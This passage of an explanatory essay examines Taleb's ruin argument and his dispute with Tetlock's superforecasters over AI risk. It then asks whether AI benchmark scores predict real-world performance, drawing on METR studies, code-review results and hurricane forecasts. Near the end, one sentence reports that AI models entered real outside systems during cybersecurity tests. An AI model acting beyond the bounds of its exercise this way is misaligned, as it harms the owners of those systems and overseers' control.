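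Their other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this argument doesn't help us choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin. If AI might prevent a different catastrophe, as Cowen hopes, then the expected harm of giving it up is infinite too.

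Taleb faces a version of this problem in Ferriss's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, a 2023 podcast interview. Like Cowen, he uses a plane as his example, but he reaches the opposite conclusion, that you don't board if you are unsure of the pilot's skill. Ferriss asks whether somebody could use the same reasoning against a new vaccine. Taleb replies that you have to compare the vaccine with COVID, which spreads from person to person, while a vaccine's side effects do not. That is sensible, but he is now weighing one risk against another. He and Cowen mainly disagree about whether there is a safe alternative.

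Taleb doesn't seem to have applied the rule to AI himself, and searches found no statement by him on p(doom). In the same interview he calls an investment in a language-model start-up a "trap". According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Bloomberg Television interview, he criticized "naive investors" who buy any company connected with AI, because the pioneers of a new technology rarely make the money. An uncontrollable superintelligence seems to be the kind of ruin his rule covers, but we can't infer from his doubts about AI shares whether he considers one plausible.

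### Taleb against the superforecasters

Someone has to judge which ruin scenarios are plausible enough for the rule to apply, and Taleb and Tetlock disagree about whether that judgment requires a probability. Their dispute began with COVID. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued that pandemic deaths have such a fat tail that forecasting a single figure is pointless, and that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for acting early. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" for using "sports-like" tournaments to assess extreme risks.

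In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that this was never the goal. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organizers chose questions with outcomes that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods probably work less well as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping.

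Taleb's critics reply that his side also has to judge probabilities. Society doesn't have the resources to prevent every conceivable disaster, so people must decide which ones to take seriously, and that means judging how likely each one is, even if they never write down a number. Without some way to screen out far-fetched threats, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The critics ask how improbable a story would have to be before Taleb's side dismissed it.

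Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the choice with hypothetical figures based on earlier tournaments. Someone who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters, or 67% with ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% raises those rates to 90% and 96%. Tetlock and colleagues use this to show that a forecaster's accuracy and a policymaker's caution are separate matters. But the example also shows that forecasting skill helps less when someone is extremely cautious, which supports Taleb's case more than theirs.

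*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) responds to Tetlock but leaves most of his points aside, saying that earlier papers cover them. It repeats that skill at predicting whether losses will pass a threshold gives no information about how large the losses will be. It also denies that recognizing a fat tail is a forecast. Processes that multiply, such as contagion, tend to produce fat tails, and we can know this without estimating the chance of any particular pandemic. Taleb and his colleagues also doubt that better probabilities would change decisions, and ask whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%.

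Tetlock's example is hard to dismiss. A president who raised their estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% in the fall of 2019 would have had good reason to prepare. Taleb and his co-authors ask why the superforecasters aren't rich, but shortly before that they object that the returns of Taleb's own hedging strategy would prove nothing because they would be a single track record.

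Taleb is right that we can sort many risks by how they work. A drowning in a swimming pool doesn't make another next door more likely, but a COVID death does. This answers Tetlock only where people agree on the mechanism, though, and they disagree even about modified crops. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab says the chain of events feared in the 2014 paper ignores biological constraints. The 2014 paper also dismisses some natural risks as "practically of probability zero" because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. This is reasonable, but it is still a judgment about probability. With superintelligent AI, people disagree about whether the mechanism for ruin exists at all, so we still have to answer Tetlock's question.

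### Deciding without a single number

Some policies make sense across a wide range of estimates. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends building institutions that reduce the harm AI already does and make us better able to handle new dangers as we learn about them. These institutions would be worth having even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible. People who disagree about the odds, including Cowen, also support research on AI safety.

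A rough calculation shows which policy choices depend on the risk estimate. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save about 3 million lives in expectation if the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were correct, and 24 million if the experts' estimate of 3% were. Anyone who thinks the measure is worth adopting to save 3 million lives can support it without deciding which group to believe. A more drastic measure, such as a long halt to AI development, might be worthwhile at 24 million but not at 3 million. The calculation still requires judgment, because the tenth is a guess and the expected saving would be less than one life if the risk were one in a billion.

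Carpenter and colleagues worry about harms nobody has thought of, and would replace the single number with estimates for many detailed scenarios. In their proposal, an agency writes a specific story of how an AI disaster unfolds. Insurance underwriters independent of the writers estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do, taking into account any real incidents in the meantime. The agency combines their answers into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on another. The stories are more useful if they include the steps at which somebody could have prevented the disaster.

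This would answer part of Taleb's objection, because the underwriters estimate the size of the losses as well as their probability. It should also help with what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues don't expect it to uncover every danger.

The US government's terrorism insurance program already requires insurers to work through attacks that have never happened, specified down to the street corner and the hour. But insurers mainly have to estimate what they would lose if the attack took place. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask how likely each disaster is, and an underwriter with no past cases would have to guess, much as the 2022 forecasters did. The loss estimates could still be useful without those odds. A hospital can work out how many days of backup power it needs without knowing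 how likely an AI system is to bring down the grid.

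## Do benchmark scores show what AI can do in the real world?

Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, applied Taleb's term to his own field in *AI and the ludic fallacy* (2016). He argued that AI researchers commit the fallacy when they collect examples from the world, train and test their systems on them, and rarely find out whether the results hold up outside the dataset. He used robotics as the real-world test, because there "a few percent error rate on a dataset may indicate a disaster."

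Piekniewski builds on the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Piekniewski thought that nothing had changed in almost 30 years except that AI could now play Go and a few Atari games. He calls this contrast the ludic fallacy, which isn't quite right, because a machine that plays Go well and walks badly just has uneven skills. The fallacy would be to infer from its skill at Go that it will soon walk well.

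Piekniewski also wrote that earlier AI booms had ended when the technology was applied to a task outside its model world, such as translating Russian in the 1960s. He bet that the self-driving car would "demolish the current AI hype." By self-driving he meant full autonomy (level 5), in which a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

So far Piekniewski has been right that there would be no level 5 car, but wrong that its absence would end the AI boom. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, sells driverless rides in several American cities, but only within areas it has mapped and chosen, which falls short of level 5. Piekniewski had noticed that most working robots were in factories, where engineers can restrict what happens, and Waymo's service areas are a much looser version of the same solution. Meanwhile the boom has moved on to language models. Newsroom America's *METR's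 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster" stock market debut. Piekniewski set no deadline, so he could still be right about the boom.

### What a score leaves out

His remark about error rates points to a general problem. A benchmark usually counts every error the same, while mistakes at work range from a typo to a deleted database. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 tasks, 990 of them minor and 10 critical. Each failure does 1 unit of damage on a minor task and 1,000 units on a critical one. A system that makes 20 errors scores 98%. If all 20 are on minor tasks, the damage is 20 units, but if they include the 10 critical tasks, it is 10,010. A system that made 50 errors, all on minor tasks, would score only 95% and do 50 units of damage.

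If the 20 errors fall at random, the average loss is about 220 units. But about 82% of the time, none of them falls on a task where an error causes a large loss, and the total loss is 20 units. A company that tried the system on one batch of 1,000 tasks would therefore probably lose 20 units and might think the system is eleven times safer than it is.

Errors can also compound over a long job. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. This assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. Those conditions hold in a dice game but rarely in real work, so quoting the 36% as a fact about AI agents is a minor case of the ludic fallacy. A system that noticed and fixed half its errors would succeed 61% of the time, and one that fixed nine in ten would succeed 90% of the time.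 If the errors always came together, so that 2% of jobs went wrong throughout and the rest went perfectly, the success rate would stay at 98%.

A model can also score too well because its training data included the questions and answers, so it remembers solutions instead of working them out. And developers can game a leaderboard, a public ranking of models, by entering many versions and advertising the best. If 20 versions each had a true success rate of 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, the highest score would be about 92% on average, purely by luck. Testing with new questions would reveal both problems. But even if a model fairly scored 98% on its only attempt at a new test, the score wouldn't show how much harm its errors would cause.

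### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Even on very easy questions, the best models are less dependable than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

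These five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could succeed but didn't do so reliably. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This is consistent with Moravec's observation that perception is harder for computers than reasoning.

The 85.8% does not measure how reliably models handle everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Models presumably do better on easy questions that were not selected this way. And the test is still an exam, with one-step questions and a marking scheme.

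### Code that passes the tests

Some evidence from software development is closer to real work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems taken from real open-source programs. A model writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether the maintainers, who decide what goes into these programs, would accept the fixes that passed.

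Four maintainers of three programs reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of those fixes only had poor style, but others broke something else in the program or didn't solve the problem.

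METR does not treat this gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer complains. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. The gap showed signs of growing over time, but these faded when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

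Automated tests can be too strict as well. Maintainers also reviewed some fixes that the grader had failed, and found an acceptable one for one problem out of 27. OpenAI explains that programmers write these tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works may fail.

METR has also measured whether AI makes programmers faster. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

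METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025. Developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the experiment probably understated the benefit. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

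A newer pilot avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows that the newer model is more useful to people on at least one task, whose result can be measured by timing the program. The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

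Output inside AI companies is another possible measure. Anthropic's staff add eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and the maintainers' verdicts give reason to doubt that.

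### How long a task can AI handle?

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

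As METR (2026) explains, a 27-hour horizon refers to the human labor a model can replace, and the model usually finishes much sooner. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon would be a little over five hours at 80%.

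The horizons are imprecise too. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to show that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

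The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at work that is hard to score but are further behind in it than in coding.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work inside the company, with similarly uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They complete 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

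In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that benchmarks wildly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. He converts the benchmark estimates from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, instead of taking them directly from METR's tests, so the conversion could account for some of the difference.

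Another objection, which Naam himself lists, is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand to an agent were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. People who build benchmarks try to remove impossible tasks, but at work people often learn that a task is impossible only by failing at it. Employers still face the gap between benchmark scores and results at work, but part of it may come from the tasks rather than the agents.

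### Where the skill carries over

Recent results in mathematics contradict Piekniewski's claim that AI "can fundamentally only deal with the stuff it has seen before," at least if "seen before" means that the answer was in the data. Among the recent gains of language models, Kelly and colleagues list a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. No model could have memorized these results, because nobody had produced them before.

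Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI, however. The rules don't change, a computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt does little harm. A model that solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its tries would score 1% on a benchmark that allowed a single try. But with 300 independent tries and a reliable proof checker, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one proof. The score would greatly understate how useful the model is to a mathematician.

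Hurricane forecasting is a tougher test because nobody writes the questions and the storms haven't happened yet. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

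This is strong evidence that the model works outside the laboratory, although it covers only part of one season. Hurricane forecasting is also a real-world problem on which a model should do well, because forecasters have decades of records, the physics stays the same, and they learn within days whether a forecast was right. By the three earlier checks, it is much closer to fire insurance than to a new factory. Average accuracy still doesn't show how much harm the errors cause, since an error of 50 miles matters far more near a city than over open ocean.

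Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so skills meant for an exercise also worked outside it.

### When to trust a score

Benchmark scores can therefore overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. The best clue to which is whether somebody can easily check the result before it does harm. If they can, they can throw away the failures and keep the attempt that worked, as a mathematician does with a proof checker, so a single-try score is likely to be too low. If they can't, as when a driverless car makes a turn, every attempt counts, and the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured matters more than the usual score.

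Scores also tend to be too high when a job includes things the grader ignores. The maintainers cared about style and the rest of the program, and METR's staff wanted evaluations worth running, which no automated test can judge. Scores tend to be too low when the test rejects valid answers or withholds help a user would give, such as a comment on the first draft.

Taleb contrasted people who do well in exams with people who do well outside them. AI systems that do well on benchmarks often do well in real use too, and the hurricane forecasts are hard to explain otherwise. But where checking is expensive and a few errors could be ruinous, even a trial on the buyer's own tasks may mislead. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the trial would miss all the expensive errors about four times out of five.
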